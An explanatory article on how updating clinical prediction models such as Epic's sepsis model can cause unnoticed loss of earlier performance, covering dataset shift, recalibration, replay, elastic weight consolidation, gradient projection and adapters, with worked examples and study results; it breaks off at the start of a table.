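# Safety risks of updating clinical prediction models: unnoticed loss of earlier abilities and how hospitals check for it

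## What is a clinical prediction model, and why is it updated after release?

A clinical prediction model estimates the chance that a patient has or will develop a condition, using clinical data such as age, diagnoses, vital signs and laboratory results. Hospitals use these models to identify patients who may have sepsis (a response to infection that damages the body's organs), who may soon need intensive care, or who may die during their stay. A model may be a formula with a few predictors, a combination of many decision trees, or a neural network that analyzes X-rays.

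Vendors and hospitals update these models after release because patients, treatments, laboratory equipment and record-keeping change. An update is any change to a deployed model's parameters (the numbers learned in training), its inputs or its alert threshold. Most updates aim to restore or improve accuracy, and many do. But an update can raise accuracy on the newest data while lowering it for a hospital, patient group or outcome for which the older version was accurate. Machine-learning researchers call a large loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting when it is caused by training on new data.

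### From patient record to alert

Epic Systems, a US company that sells electronic health record software, released a sepsis prediction model in 2018 and a rebuilt version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that by August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

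The second version uses 66 features from the patient's record, including age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nursing assessments and medication (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*). A gradient-boosted tree ensemble, a long series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by earlier ones, turns these features into a score from 0 to 100. The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes. A higher score means a higher risk, but the score is not a probability. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) warn in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis.

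The hospital chooses a threshold, and when a patient's score reaches it, the record system shows a clinician an alert. Epic suggested a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation and left the final choice to each health system. Those thresholds can differ widely. Among the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, catching 60% of sepsis cases required a threshold of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta.

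### Measuring performance

Tuttle and colleagues tested the second version at three hospitals in the Boston area between August and October 2024. In this silent trial, the model ran on live data, but clinicians did not see its scores. The table sorts the 31,951 hospital stays by whether the score reached 25 and whether the patient developed sepsis. The counts for patients without sepsis are calculated, with rounding, from the published specificity of 87.6%, which is the share of those patients the model correctly did not flag.

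| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached 25 | 650 | 3,832 | 4,482 |
| Score stayed below 25 | 399 | 27,070 | 27,469 |
| Total | 1,049 | 30,902 | 31,951 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, here 650 of 1,049, or 62%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, here 650 of 4,482, or 14.5%, which is about six false alarms for every true one. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity by catching more sepsis, but it usually lowers PPV by adding more false alarms.

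AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Here it was 0.86. That figure uses one score per stay, which is the highest in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. When Tuttle and colleagues assessed predictions hour by hour, the AUROC dropped to 0.62 and the PPV to 4%. Anyone comparing an old version with a new one therefore has to calculate these figures the same way for both.

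A model can rank patients well and still give them the wrong risks. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about one in ten patients with a predicted risk of 10% go on to have the outcome. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* (Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with an excellent AUROC of 0.9 that adds ten percentage points to the risk of every low-risk patient. A patient with a true risk of 0.1% would get a prediction of 10.1%, and a hospital that intervenes at 10% would give that patient an unnecessary intervention.

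### Why an unchanged model can get worse

A locked model's parameters stay fixed after release until someone issues a new version. These parameters capture how patient data related to outcomes in the training data. If the hospital's data later differ from the training data, which is called dataset shift, the model still applies the old relationship.

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes three ways the data can shift. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the risk for any given input stays the same, as when a model trained on elderly patients is used on a younger population. In label shift, the outcome becomes more or less common, but patients with the outcome have the same characteristics as before. In concept shift, the relationship between inputs and outcome changes. This can happen when new clinical guidelines give the same patient a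 different label.

Label shift alone can make an alert less useful. If the sepsis rate in the Boston trial had been half as high, with the same sensitivity and specificity, the PPV would have been about 8% instead of 14.5%, without any change to the model.

Models often need updating for mundane reasons. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* (2026) points out that laboratory results vary with the method, instrument and reagents, so a model trained on one analytical platform may do poorly on another even when the tests are nominally standardised. But a new test does not always cause trouble. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri and colleagues (2025) found no data shift at two hospitals that had switched to a high-sensitivity test for troponin, a marker of heart damage. They did detect a shift at another hospital when staff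 changed how many tests they ran for BNP (a marker of heart failure) and D-dimer (a marker of clotting). Patient mix also mattered, as models transferred well from academic to community hospitals but not the other way round.

COVID-19 brought new diagnosis codes into the records, and models trained on the older codes lost accuracy from 2020 onwards, according to *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers* (2024). *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found that alerts from Epic's sepsis model jumped even though the hospitals had fewer patients because elective surgery had been cancelled. The University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI) presented the finding as a case of dataset shift.

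Locked models decay at very different rates. Guan and colleagues review a study in which models that predicted death in hospital from 1.83 million Maryland discharge records stayed effective for more than a year after training, then gradually declined. In another study, seven models for acute kidney injury continued to rank patients by risk about as well over nine years, but their calibration drifted. Dutta and colleagues found no drift in Epic's second sepsis model over five and a half months at Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system. Locking a model also keeps out harmful updates. In *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) weigh that benefit against the risk of decay and argue that hospitals need their own units to monitor and maintain these models.

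### Kinds of update, and who makes them

The smallest update is a new alert threshold. Each patient's score stays the same, but the alert fires for more or fewer patients. Hospitals normally make this change themselves.

Recalibration changes the predicted risks and leaves the rest of the model alone. A common form takes the old prediction p, converts it to log-odds, and fits two numbers, a and b, to recent patients:

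log-odds(new p) = a + b × log-odds(old p)

Guan and colleagues give the example of a model trained where 10% of patients have sepsis and then used where 20% do. If the shift is purely a label shift, the correction is to multiply everyone's odds by 2.25 (a = 0.81, b = 1). A prediction of 10% becomes 20%, and one of 30% becomes 49%. As long as b is positive, recalibration doesn't change the order of patients or the AUROC. A hospital's own data team can recalibrate the model if it outputs probabilities; otherwise the developer has to do it.

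Refitting on recent data re-estimates all the parameters using only patients from the latest period or the local site. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* (2023) notes that the new model discards what was learned in the original development and may not even use the same predictors. The vendor and the hospital can share the work of refitting. At Mass General Brigham, Epic fixed the model's design, its inputs and the settings that govern training; the health system matched the inputs to its own records and trained the model on about 250,000 local encounters. Wong and colleagues call the equivalent step at their four sites fine-tuning rather than training. The difference in wording matters because a model can lose earlier learning at a new site only if its training there starts from the vendor's parameters rather than from scratch.

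Refitting a model on all the data keeps earlier patients in the training set alongside new ones, but it requires still having the earlier patients' records. Vendors are better placed to do this than hospitals, which seldom get the training data when they buy a model.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data, and with a neural network it can include adding new layers. Meijerink and colleagues (2025) reviewed 78 articles in *Updating methods for artificial intelligence–based clinical prediction models*. The most common method, used in 30 of them, was to keep the first layer or layers of an existing network, attach new layers with random starting values, and then train the whole network. In about half of the articles, researchers adapted a model for a broad task to a specialised clinical one. Others wanted to correct for changes over time or differences between centres,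 and a few adapted a population-wide model to a single person. Vendors, researchers and hospitals with their own machine-learning staff can all fine-tune models.

The most extensive form of updating is continual learning, in which a model trains on one dataset after another while its developers try to preserve what it learned from the earlier ones. Such a system could in principle keep adjusting itself while in clinical use, but manufacturers generally lock AI devices once regulators have authorised them, according to *AEGIS* (2026), a proposal for governing adaptive medical AI. Manufacturers instead release changes in discrete versions. For example, the maker of Fibresolve, a device for diagnosing a scarring lung disease, retrained it, evaluated it on a separate test set and checked it against the previous version before release, according to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer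 System* (2026).

Comparisons of updating methods for regression models have found that the best method depends on factors such as how much new data there is and how common the outcome is.

### What counts as an earlier task

To say that an update made a model forget something, we have to specify what the model could do before. An earlier task is an outcome, hospital, patient group or period for which the model performed acceptably before the update.

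An earlier task can be an outcome, a hospital or a patient group. The outcome sense is the most familiar in machine learning. When the maker of FractureDetect, a tool that finds fractures on X-rays, extended it from wrists to ankles, elbows and other body parts, detecting wrist fractures became the earlier task. Mass General Brigham has one locally trained sepsis model for nine hospitals, from large academic centres to small rural-type "critical access" sites. If the next round of training relied heavily on data from the academic centres, performance at the small hospitals would be the earlier task to watch. EnsoSleep, a sleep-analysis device, first covered adults and later added children, so its performance on adults could decline.

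Forgetting what a model learned from an earlier period harms future patients who resemble the old cases, as Guan and colleagues stress. For example, a model retrained on data from the first pandemic year would still have to handle ordinary influenza later.

### How often deployed models change

In *Regulating AI Adaptation*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) reviewed US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) documents for 416 AI medical devices, with approvals up to July 2023. They counted an update when a manufacturer obtained a new approval for a device based on its own earlier one. By that measure, 101 devices had changed at least once. Manufacturers reported retraining on new data for only six, while 55 gained a new prediction task, another 21 accepted a new kind of input, and five covered a wider patient population. The median time between an approval and the next update was 17 months.

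Six is probably an undercount. The makers of another 22 devices reported changing the model but described the change only in vague phrases such as "additional algorithmic enhancements", and some of those changes may have been retraining. The count also excludes changes made without a new approval. The makers of the six devices gave little detail about their data; one wrote only that it had retrained the algorithm on a larger database.

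The pattern is similar for hospital models. Saelmans and colleagues found 56 models that published studies described as in clinical use, most of them built into hospital information systems. Developers had updated seven. Four of those updates were recalibrations, two removed predictors, and one came with no description of the method. These studies mostly report a model's launch, so they would leave out many later changes.

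More recent figures do not suggest that manufacturers are rushing to retrain their models. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had a change control plan, which lets a manufacturer make pre-agreed changes without a new submission. Hospitals can also be slow to take up a new version, even when it is better. In Wong and colleagues' study, Epic's second sepsis model beat the first at all four health systems, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84. Yet three years after the second model's release, more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

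Research on updating also focuses on different types of model from those hospitals mostly use. About 94% of the articles in Meijerink and colleagues' review dealt with neural networks, and two thirds used medical images. The review deliberately excluded regression methods, but it also found little on types it did include, such as random forests. Random forests, logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees made up more than three quarters of the 56 models in clinical use that Saelmans and colleagues found.

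## How does an update make a model forget, and how can training prevent it?

Unless its developers build in separate parts, a neural network uses the same parameters for every hospital, age group and outcome. Changing those parameters to suit new patients therefore changes the predictions for earlier patients too.

Training adjusts the parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the predictions are from the recorded outcomes. At each step, the training program calculates the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. When a team updates a model on new data alone, the loss covers only the new patients. A step that improves predictions for them may worsen predictions for earlier patients, but the loss doesn't include those errors, so later steps do nothing to correct them.

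McCloskey and Cohen in 1989, and Ratcliff in 1990, showed that simple networks forgot drastically after even a little training on new data. Hinton and colleagues had expected milder damage in 1986, suggesting that the many small changes might mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier tasks (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024, *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*). The same network can learn both the old and new tasks if the training data mix them, so the forgetting isn't due to a lack of capacity.

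### A model with one parameter

Suppose a model has a single parameter, w. Its loss on the earlier task is (w − 2)² and its loss on the new task is (w − 5)². The first version of the model has w = 2, so its loss on the earlier task is zero.

A team now updates the model on the new task alone. The gradient of the new loss is 2(w − 5), which is −6 at w = 2. With a step size of 0.1, the first step moves w from 2 to 2.6, and each later step covers a fifth of the remaining distance to 5.

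| | w | Loss on earlier task | Loss on new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| After 1 step on new data | 2.6 | 0.36 | 5.76 |
| After 10 steps on new data | 4.68 | 7.17 | 0.10 |
| When training on new data ends | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| After training on both tasks together | 3.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

The first step barely raises the earlier task's loss, which is almost flat around w = 2. Between the tenth step and the end of training, however, the earlier task's loss rises by 1.83, while the new task's loss falls by only 0.10. Training on both tasks together minimises the sum of the two losses, which puts w halfway between 2 and 5.

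### Backward transfer

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, proposed a standard measure of forgetting called backward transfer (BWT). A team trains a model on T tasks in order and tests it on each task's held-out data after every stage. If R(j, i) is the performance on task i after training on task j, then

BWT = (1 / (T − 1)) × Σ (R(T, i) − R(i, i)), summed over i = 1 to T − 1

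Each term is the model's performance on a task at the end of all training minus its performance just after it learned that task, so a negative value means forgetting.

For example, suppose a team trains a model on hospitals A, B and C in turn. The AUROC at hospital A falls from 0.86 after the first stage to 0.78 at the end, while the AUROC at hospital B rises from 0.82 to 0.84. Backward transfer is the average of these changes, −0.08 and +0.02, which is −0.03. Because the average greatly understates the loss at hospital A, the team also needs the separate figures. It also needs to check how well the model learned hospital C, since a model that learns nothing new will have a backward transfer of zero.

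Forgetting occurs when an updated model does worse on the same kind of patients as before, whereas in dataset shift the patients change and the model stays the same. In the one-parameter example, dataset shift causes the loss of 9 when w = 2 is used for new patients, and forgetting causes the loss of 9 when w = 5 is used for earlier patients. Hospitals can easily confuse the two because a shift is often the reason for the update. To separate them, a team can run the old and new versions on the same earlier records, so that any difference in performance must come from the update.

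### Regression and tree models

Teams usually refit regression and tree models from scratch. A refitted model never learned from the earlier patients, so strictly speaking it has nothing to forget. But if it replaces a version that did learn from them, the hospital loses the same ability it would have lost through forgetting.

The loss in logistic regression normally has a single lowest point, so the final coefficients depend on the training data and not on where training started. If the data contain only recent patients, the old coefficients have no influence, just as training on the new task alone always ends at w = 5. A tree model divides patients into branches using patterns in its training data. If a team fits a tree model to twelve months of data with hardly any influenza, the model may have no branch suited to influenza patients and will base their predictions on other patients. Feng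 and colleagues also use the term catastrophic forgetting for this kind of retraining.

Even recalibration can make a model worse at an earlier task. If a health system applied the sepsis correction from the previous section at a hospital where the sepsis rate had not risen, the model would predict a 20% risk for a patient whose true risk was 10%.

### Retraining on all the data

The simplest protection is to refit the model on all the old and new data, which is called cumulative retraining. Van de Ven and colleagues say companies commonly do this from scratch, despite the computation required. In *Continual Learning of Longitudinal Health Records*, Armstrong and Clifton (2021) treat cumulative retraining as a "soft upper bound" for judging methods that keep less data.

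Cumulative retraining avoids most forgetting, but it does not guarantee good performance for every group. The compromise at w = 3.5 assumes that the two tasks count equally. If the data contain 900 new patients and 100 earlier ones, the lowest average loss is at w = 4.7, where the loss is 0.09 for the new patients and 7.29 for the earlier ones. The model then performs poorly for the earlier patients even though they are in the training set. A more flexible model could avoid this by learning a different relationship for each group, provided its inputs showed which group a patient belonged to.

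Old records can also preserve patterns that no longer apply. *Enhancing Antidiabetic Drug Selection Using Transformers* describes a model that predicts which diabetes drug a doctor will prescribe. It was more accurate when trained on the past five years of data than on the past ten. The researchers suspect that new drugs explain the difference. One biosimilar insulin came on the market only in 2020, so when the training period was extended from two years to ten, the number of prescriptions for it stayed at 59 and their share of the data fell from 0.23% to 0.03%.

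Whether old data help depends on the dataset. In *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023) simulated training a model at successive dates and then using it on later patients. Their six data sources included cancer registries, intensive care records, liver transplant waiting lists and chest X-rays. At each date they compared training on all past data with training on only the last four periods (months or years, depending on the source). They also cut the full history down to the size of the recent sample, to separate the effect of older data from that of having more data. Training on all past data was best in many cases, but in others training on recent data did better. These tests measure how well a model handles future patients, so training on recent data could score better even if it made the model worse for an earlier group.

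### Replay

Replay keeps a sample of earlier records and mixes them into training on new data. The loss then includes errors on earlier patients, as it does in cumulative retraining, but the team has to store and process far less data. A small sample can be enough because learning something new generally takes more training than retaining it. Armstrong and Clifton kept 256 examples per task, about 5% of the training data in one intensive care dataset and 0.5% in another. In their experiments, only replay methods stayed stable over a long series of tasks.

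The team must decide how much weight the stored patients get. A common rule, which King, Krueger and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Domain Incremental Continual Learning Benchmark for ICU Time Series Model Transportability*, is

loss = (1/s) × loss on current data + (1 − 1/s) × loss on stored data

where s is the number of hospitals or other data sources so far. At the second hospital, old and new data each get half the weight. By the fifth, the stored examples get 80%. If there are few of them, the model may start to memorise those particular patients instead of learning what they have in common with others. King and colleagues therefore tried swapping the two weights, so that the stored data get 1/s, and spreading the stored examples through training so that the model sees each one at most once.

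Another option is to train a second model to generate artificial patient records and replay those. This avoids storing real records, but the artificial ones have to be realistic. Hospital records are hard to imitate because they contain long sequences of measurements with many gaps.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) discourages changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier tasks. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced it at the AI company DeepMind. They add a penalty to the loss on the new data:

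total loss = new loss + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ,old)²

Here θᵢ is a parameter, θᵢ,old is its value before the update, and Fᵢ estimates how much the parameter mattered for the earlier task. The team chooses λ, which sets the overall strength of the penalty. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that pulls each parameter back towards its old value and is stiffer for more important parameters.

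Near the lowest point of the old loss, F equals the second derivative of that loss. In the one-parameter example, F is 2, so with λ = 1 the penalty is (w − 2)², which is the same as the old loss. The update therefore ends at w = 3.5, as it would if the model were trained on both tasks. With λ = 2 it ends at w = 3, where the old loss is 1 and the new loss is 4. With λ = 0.5 it ends at w = 4, where the old loss is 4 and the new loss is 1. The match with joint training is exact only because the old loss here is quadratic. In a real network, the penalty approximates the old loss near the old parameters and becomes less reliable further away.

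With one parameter, EWC can only compromise between the old and new tasks. It works better when the model has parameters that the earlier task doesn't need. Suppose the model has a second parameter, v, which starts at 0 and has no effect on the earlier task. The old loss is still (w − 2)², but the new loss is now (w + v − 5)².

| Training method | w | v | Loss on earlier task | Loss on new task |
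|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data alone | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 0 |
| Same penalty on both parameters | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| EWC, with a penalty on w only | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary training changes both parameters equally, which worsens performance on the earlier task unnecessarily. EWC lets v change without penalty because its F is zero, and finds a setting that performs both tasks perfectly. Kirkpatrick and colleagues argue that such settings probably exist for large networks, because many different parameter settings give the same performance. When they trained a network on a series of handwritten-digit tasks, penalizing changes to every parameter equally restricted the network too much to learn the second task well.

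The F values come from the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the model's predicted probabilities are to each parameter. For each earlier patient, the team takes the derivative of the log of the predicted probability of an outcome with respect to the parameter, and squares it. It averages the result over the possible outcomes, weighted by the probabilities the model gives them, and then over all the patients. For a model with a yes-or-no outcome, this simplifies to

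Fᵢ = average of p(1 − p) × (∂z/∂θᵢ)²

where p is the predicted risk and z is its log-odds. A parameter therefore gets a high value if changing it would move the log-odds of many earlier patients, especially those with risks near 50%.

Because F is an average over earlier patients, EWC can give small groups little protection. In a logistic regression, ∂z/∂θᵢ is the value of input i. For example, an input might be 1 for patients with a certain condition and 0 for everyone else, and the patients with the condition might have a predicted risk of 20%. If every earlier patient had the condition, F for that input's coefficient would be 0.16. If only 1% had it, F would be 0.0016, and an update could make the same change to the coefficient with a hundredth of the penalty, even if predictions for those patients depended heavily on it.

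Software packages also calculate F in different ways. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compares five of them. The most common shortcut adds up the gradients for a batch of examples before squaring them, so positive and negative gradients can cancel out. On a series of image-recognition tasks, this shortcut gave an average accuracy of 83.4%, against 84.9% for the exact calculation and 69.5% without EWC. The exact calculation on only 500 earlier examples gave 84.6%, so a team short of computing power would do better to run the exact calculation on fewer patients than to use the shortcut. On an easier set of tasks, the best λ for the shortcut was orders of magnitude larger than for the exact method, so a hospital cannot safely copy λ from someone else's paper.

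Clinical researchers have also used different versions of EWC. King and colleagues calculate F from a stored sample of patients. Amrollahi, Shashikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging clinical data across healthcare institutions for continual learning*, combine EWC with replay and estimate F from a running average of squared gradients during training. A poor result for EWC in one study may therefore partly reflect how the researchers calculated the penalty.

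### Gradient projection

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method, gradient episodic memory (GEM), checks each training step before taking it. GEM stores some examples from every earlier task. At each step it calculates the gradient g on the new data and a gradient gₖ on the stored examples from each earlier task k. It then checks whether

g · gₖ ≥ 0 for every earlier task k

A negative product means the proposed step would raise the loss on that task. GEM then replaces g with the closest vector that satisfies all the conditions. Unlike a penalty that holds parameters near their old values, this rule lets the model improve on earlier tasks.

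In the one-parameter example, GEM allows the first step, from w = 2 to w = 2.6, because the gradient of the old loss is zero at w = 2. Any further move towards 5 would raise the old loss, so training stops there with the new task mostly unlearned. With the second parameter, v, GEM still blocks further changes to w but lets v keep rising to 2.4. The new loss reaches 0, while the old loss stays at 0.36 because of the first step. A smaller step size would reduce the old loss.

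The check covers only the examples the team stored, and it is reliable only for small steps. It also calculates a gradient for every earlier task at each step, so it needs much more computation as tasks accumulate.

### Separate modules

A team can prevent forgetting entirely by freezing the old parameters and adding new ones for each task. *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues, 2019) describes a compact way to do this, using small modules called adapters inserted between the layers of a trained network. Each adapter takes the d numbers that a layer produces, compresses them to m numbers, expands them back to d, and adds the result to the original values. An adapter has 2md + d + m parameters, which is 99,136 when d = 768 and m = 64. The adapters have almost no effect on the network at first, and training then changes them while the original parameters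 stay fixed.

On 17 text-classification tasks, the adapters added about 1.1% to the network's parameters per task and came within 0.4 percentage points of the average accuracy of full fine-tuning. These were not clinical tasks, but adapters prevent forgetting regardless of the kind of data, because predictions for an earlier task stay exactly the same as long as the software loads that task's original module.

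The difficulty is knowing which module to load. A hospital knows a patient's site and age, but it may not know whether a patient with breathing problems has influenza or COVID-19. If the modules correspond to diseases, choosing a module requires a diagnosis. Separately trained modules also cannot learn from one another, as *I2I* (2023) points out, so a small hospital's module would not improve when a later module is trained on thousands of similar patients elsewhere.

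### What hospitals need to keep and share

| Method | What the team must keep | When it needs task labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative retraining | All earlier records | Not needed |
| Replay | A sample of earlier records, or a model that generates artificial ones | Only to balance the sample |
| EWC | The old value and importance of each parameter | Not for individual patients, but the team must decide when a task ends |
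| GEM | A sample of records from each earlier task | During training |
| Adapters | The original network and one module per task | During training and whenever the model makes a prediction |

Many continual learning methods assume that one task ends before the next begins, but hospital practice often changes gradually. A team using EWC would therefore have to choose a date on which to record the old parameters and their importance.

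A hospital that updates a model on its own patients may still have the earlier records, but forgetting is harder to prevent when a model moves between institutions. Privacy and data-governance rules often prevent hospitals from pooling patient records. *MedCL-Bench* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls these barriers "data walls". Hospitals can pass the model from one site to the next and train it on each site's data in turn, but this sequential training causes forgetting. The rules also restrict the most direct remedies, because cumulative retraining, ordinary replay and GEM would all require sending earlier patients' records with the model.

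EWC and adapters fit these restrictions better, because only parameters and importance values have to leave the hospital. But someone must calculate the importance values while the earlier records are still available. If a vendor supplies a model without these values, the hospital cannot calculate them later from the model alone.

Amrollahi and colleagues found a way to use replay without sending the original records. They trained a sepsis model at four US health systems in turn, using data from about 104,000 intensive care patients. After the first system, they froze the network's first layer. At each site they stored that layer's output for a random sample of patients and passed these outputs to the next site with the model. Later training could then replay the stored outputs from the second layer onwards. The researchers say that no protected health information leaves a hospital in this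 design. That depends on how hard it would be to reconstruct a patient's measurements from the stored outputs, which their article does not test. The next hospital also receives the frozen layer's weights, which would make reconstruction easier.

Federated learning also keeps records on site, because several hospitals train the model at the same time and share only their changes to it. But it requires all the hospitals to be available at once, whereas vendors often add customers one by one. Amrollahi and colleagues also warn that it tends to produce an average model that may not suit any particular site well.

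A hospital with only the old model and its own current patients can still try to limit forgetting by adding a penalty during training when the new version's predictions for those patients differ too much from the old version's. Van de Ven and colleagues report that this technique, known as learning without forgetting, tends to work well when old and new inputs have a similar structure. It does not guarantee that the model will keep its earlier abilities for patients unlike those the hospital now sees.

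### Deciding what a model should forget

All these methods make it harder for a model to change, which is a drawback if the old knowledge is wrong. The better a model retains old knowledge, the worse it tends to be at learning new things, which machine-learning researchers call the stability-plasticity dilemma. Van de Ven and colleagues note that forgetting can be useful, or even necessary when a model has limited capacity. For example, if the diabetes model's developers had used EWC to protect what it had learned about prescribing before 2020, it would have been slower to learn about the new insulin.

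The objection is right about patterns that no longer apply to anyone. If every future patient in the one-parameter example follows the new pattern, joint training produces a loss of 2.25 for each of them, while training on new data alone produces none. But a pattern can be missing or rare in recent data and still apply to future patients. Influenza patients may be rare for a year and then return, and a small hospital may contribute few records to an update but use the model every day. None of the methods can distinguish obsolete patterns from those that are only rare in recent data. Replay preserves whatever is in the stored records, and EWC protects whatever the old model's predictions depended on, whether or not it is still medically sound.

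People who know the hospital therefore have to decide which earlier tasks the model should still handle. For each task, they can ask whether similar patients will come again and whether clinicians would still want the same prediction for them. If a treatment or the definition of an outcome has changed, the team can remove the affected records, correct their labels or give them less weight. It may not need to discard all the data from that period, because those records can contain other relationships that still hold.

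To help with the decision, Feng and colleagues suggest simulating the planned updates on old records to see how much a model would forget and whether older data still help. *Predicting individual patient and hospital-level discharge using machine learning* reports a test of this kind, in which the test year stayed fixed and models were trained on one to 24 months of earlier data. Going from one month to 24 improved the AUROC by 8% for planned admissions and 5% for emergencies, but going from 12 months to 24 improved it by only 0.9% and 0.6%. On those figures, a team could drop the older year with little loss in average performance. It would first need to repeat the test for each patient group it wants to protect, since performance could fall sharply for a group that makes up 1% of admissions without noticeably changing the average.

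The team also has to decide how much loss it will accept on each earlier task, because minimising average loss can leave a small group with a high loss. In the example with 900 new patients and 100 earlier ones, average loss was lowest at w = 4.7, which left the earlier patients with a loss of 7.29. If the hospital decided that no group's loss should exceed 4, it would have to choose w = 4. The loss for the 900 new patients would then rise from 0.09 to 1.

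## How much do clinical models forget in experiments?

In experiments, the losses range from a few hundredths of AUROC to most of what a model had learned. They are usually smaller when a model makes the same prediction at one hospital after another than when it learns a series of different tasks. These experiments all used stored data, so they show what an update can do to a model, but not how often hospitals have deployed updates that caused forgetting.

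### Passing a model from hospital to hospital

Amrollahi and colleagues provide the clearest measurement of forgetting on patient records, because they trained a sepsis model at four health systems in turn and tested it on every hospital's patients after each stage. They started with UC San Diego Health, then used Emory University Hospital and Grady Hospital in Atlanta, and finally Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The model was a small neural network that used 40 clinical variables to predict each hour whether an intensive care patient would develop sepsis, with the aim of four hours' warning.

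One version of the model simply continued training on each new hospital's patients, which the researchers call transfer learning. Another, called WUPERR, combined EWC with replay of stored first-layer outputs. After the first stage, the researchers chose the alert threshold at which the model caught 80% of sepsis cases at San Diego and kept it for the rest of the experiment.

With transfer learning, the PPV at San Diego fell from 37.3% after the first stage to 31.3% after the fourth, which raised the number of false alarms per true alarm from about 1.7 to 2.2. Sensitivity there also dropped below 80%, so the hospital would have had more false alarms without catching more sepsis. The AUROC at Emory fell from 0.93 to 0.90, which means the model ranked a patient without sepsis above one with sepsis about 10% of the time instead of 7%.

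WUPERR kept Emory's AUROC at 0.93 and raised PPV at San Diego, the first hospital, to 39.3%, so training at the later hospitals slightly helped there. Its final PPV was three percentage points higher than transfer learning's at Emory and two points higher at Grady. It also outperformed EWC alone, and it still outperformed transfer learning when the researchers changed the order of the hospitals. But all four sites were major academic centres, and a small rural hospital could differ from San Diego more than Emory does.

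In *Review learning* (2022), a South Korean team found a similar pattern when predicting a different outcome, cardiovascular disease, in 106,508 patients with type 2 diabetes at three hospitals. Security policies restricted the installation of automated software, so the researchers visited each hospital to train the model in person. They trained one version with transfer learning and the other by replaying artificial patient records generated from the model itself.

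When the team trained the model on the hospitals in order from largest to smallest, the final transfer learning model had an AUROC of 0.655 across all three hospitals' patients, against 0.710 with replay. The difference was larger at the first hospital, where the final model's Matthews correlation coefficient was 0.094 with transfer learning and 0.263 with replay. This coefficient is 1 for perfect yes-or-no predictions and 0 for predictions no better than chance. When the team started at the smallest hospital instead, replay raised the overall AUROC only slightly and did little for the individual hospitals. They ran each version only three times, and even the better model was mediocre at the task, so small differences between hospitals could have greatly affected the scores.

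Methods that use a penalty to protect a model from forgetting work less well when it is trained on a longer series of hospitals. Armstrong and Clifton trained networks on data from 35 hospitals, one after another, to predict death in hospital from 48 hours of intensive care records. They scored each network by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, where 50% is no better than chance.

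After training at seven hospitals, a convolutional network, which looks for local patterns (here over time), had an average balanced accuracy of 52.6% with plain fine-tuning and 57.3% with cumulative retraining on all the data. EWC also scored 52.6%, no better than plain fine-tuning, while replay scored 54.4%. After 35 hospitals, a recurrent network, which reads the measurements in sequence, scored 52.0% with plain fine-tuning and 56.9% with cumulative retraining. Armstrong and Clifton found no significant difference between EWC-type methods and plain fine-tuning once a network had trained at five or more hospitals. They suspect that each new hospital adds constraints on the parameters, until the network has little room left to learn.

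The gap of about five percentage points is large for this task, because the best of these networks was only about seven points above chance. Plain fine-tuning therefore lost most of the little skill that the task allowed. The preprint is also marked as work in progress, with several planned experiments unfinished.

When Armstrong and Clifton instead divided patients by ethnicity or by season, plain fine-tuning beat cumulative retraining in three of the four types of network they tested. They think the seasonal information in the database may be too obscured to cause serious forgetting. So training a model on one group of patients after another does not necessarily make it forget.

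### When the score averages old and new hospitals

King and colleagues started with models trained at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston and updated them on data from intensive care patients in one of four US regions. One model predicted death in hospital. Another identified which of 25 conditions a patient had, such as pneumonia or kidney failure, a task known as phenotyping. The table compares plain fine-tuning with a combination of EWC and replay. Each figure is an average over five training runs.

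| Region of the update | Mortality AUROC, plain | Mortality AUROC, protected | Phenotyping AUROC, plain | Phenotyping AUROC, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
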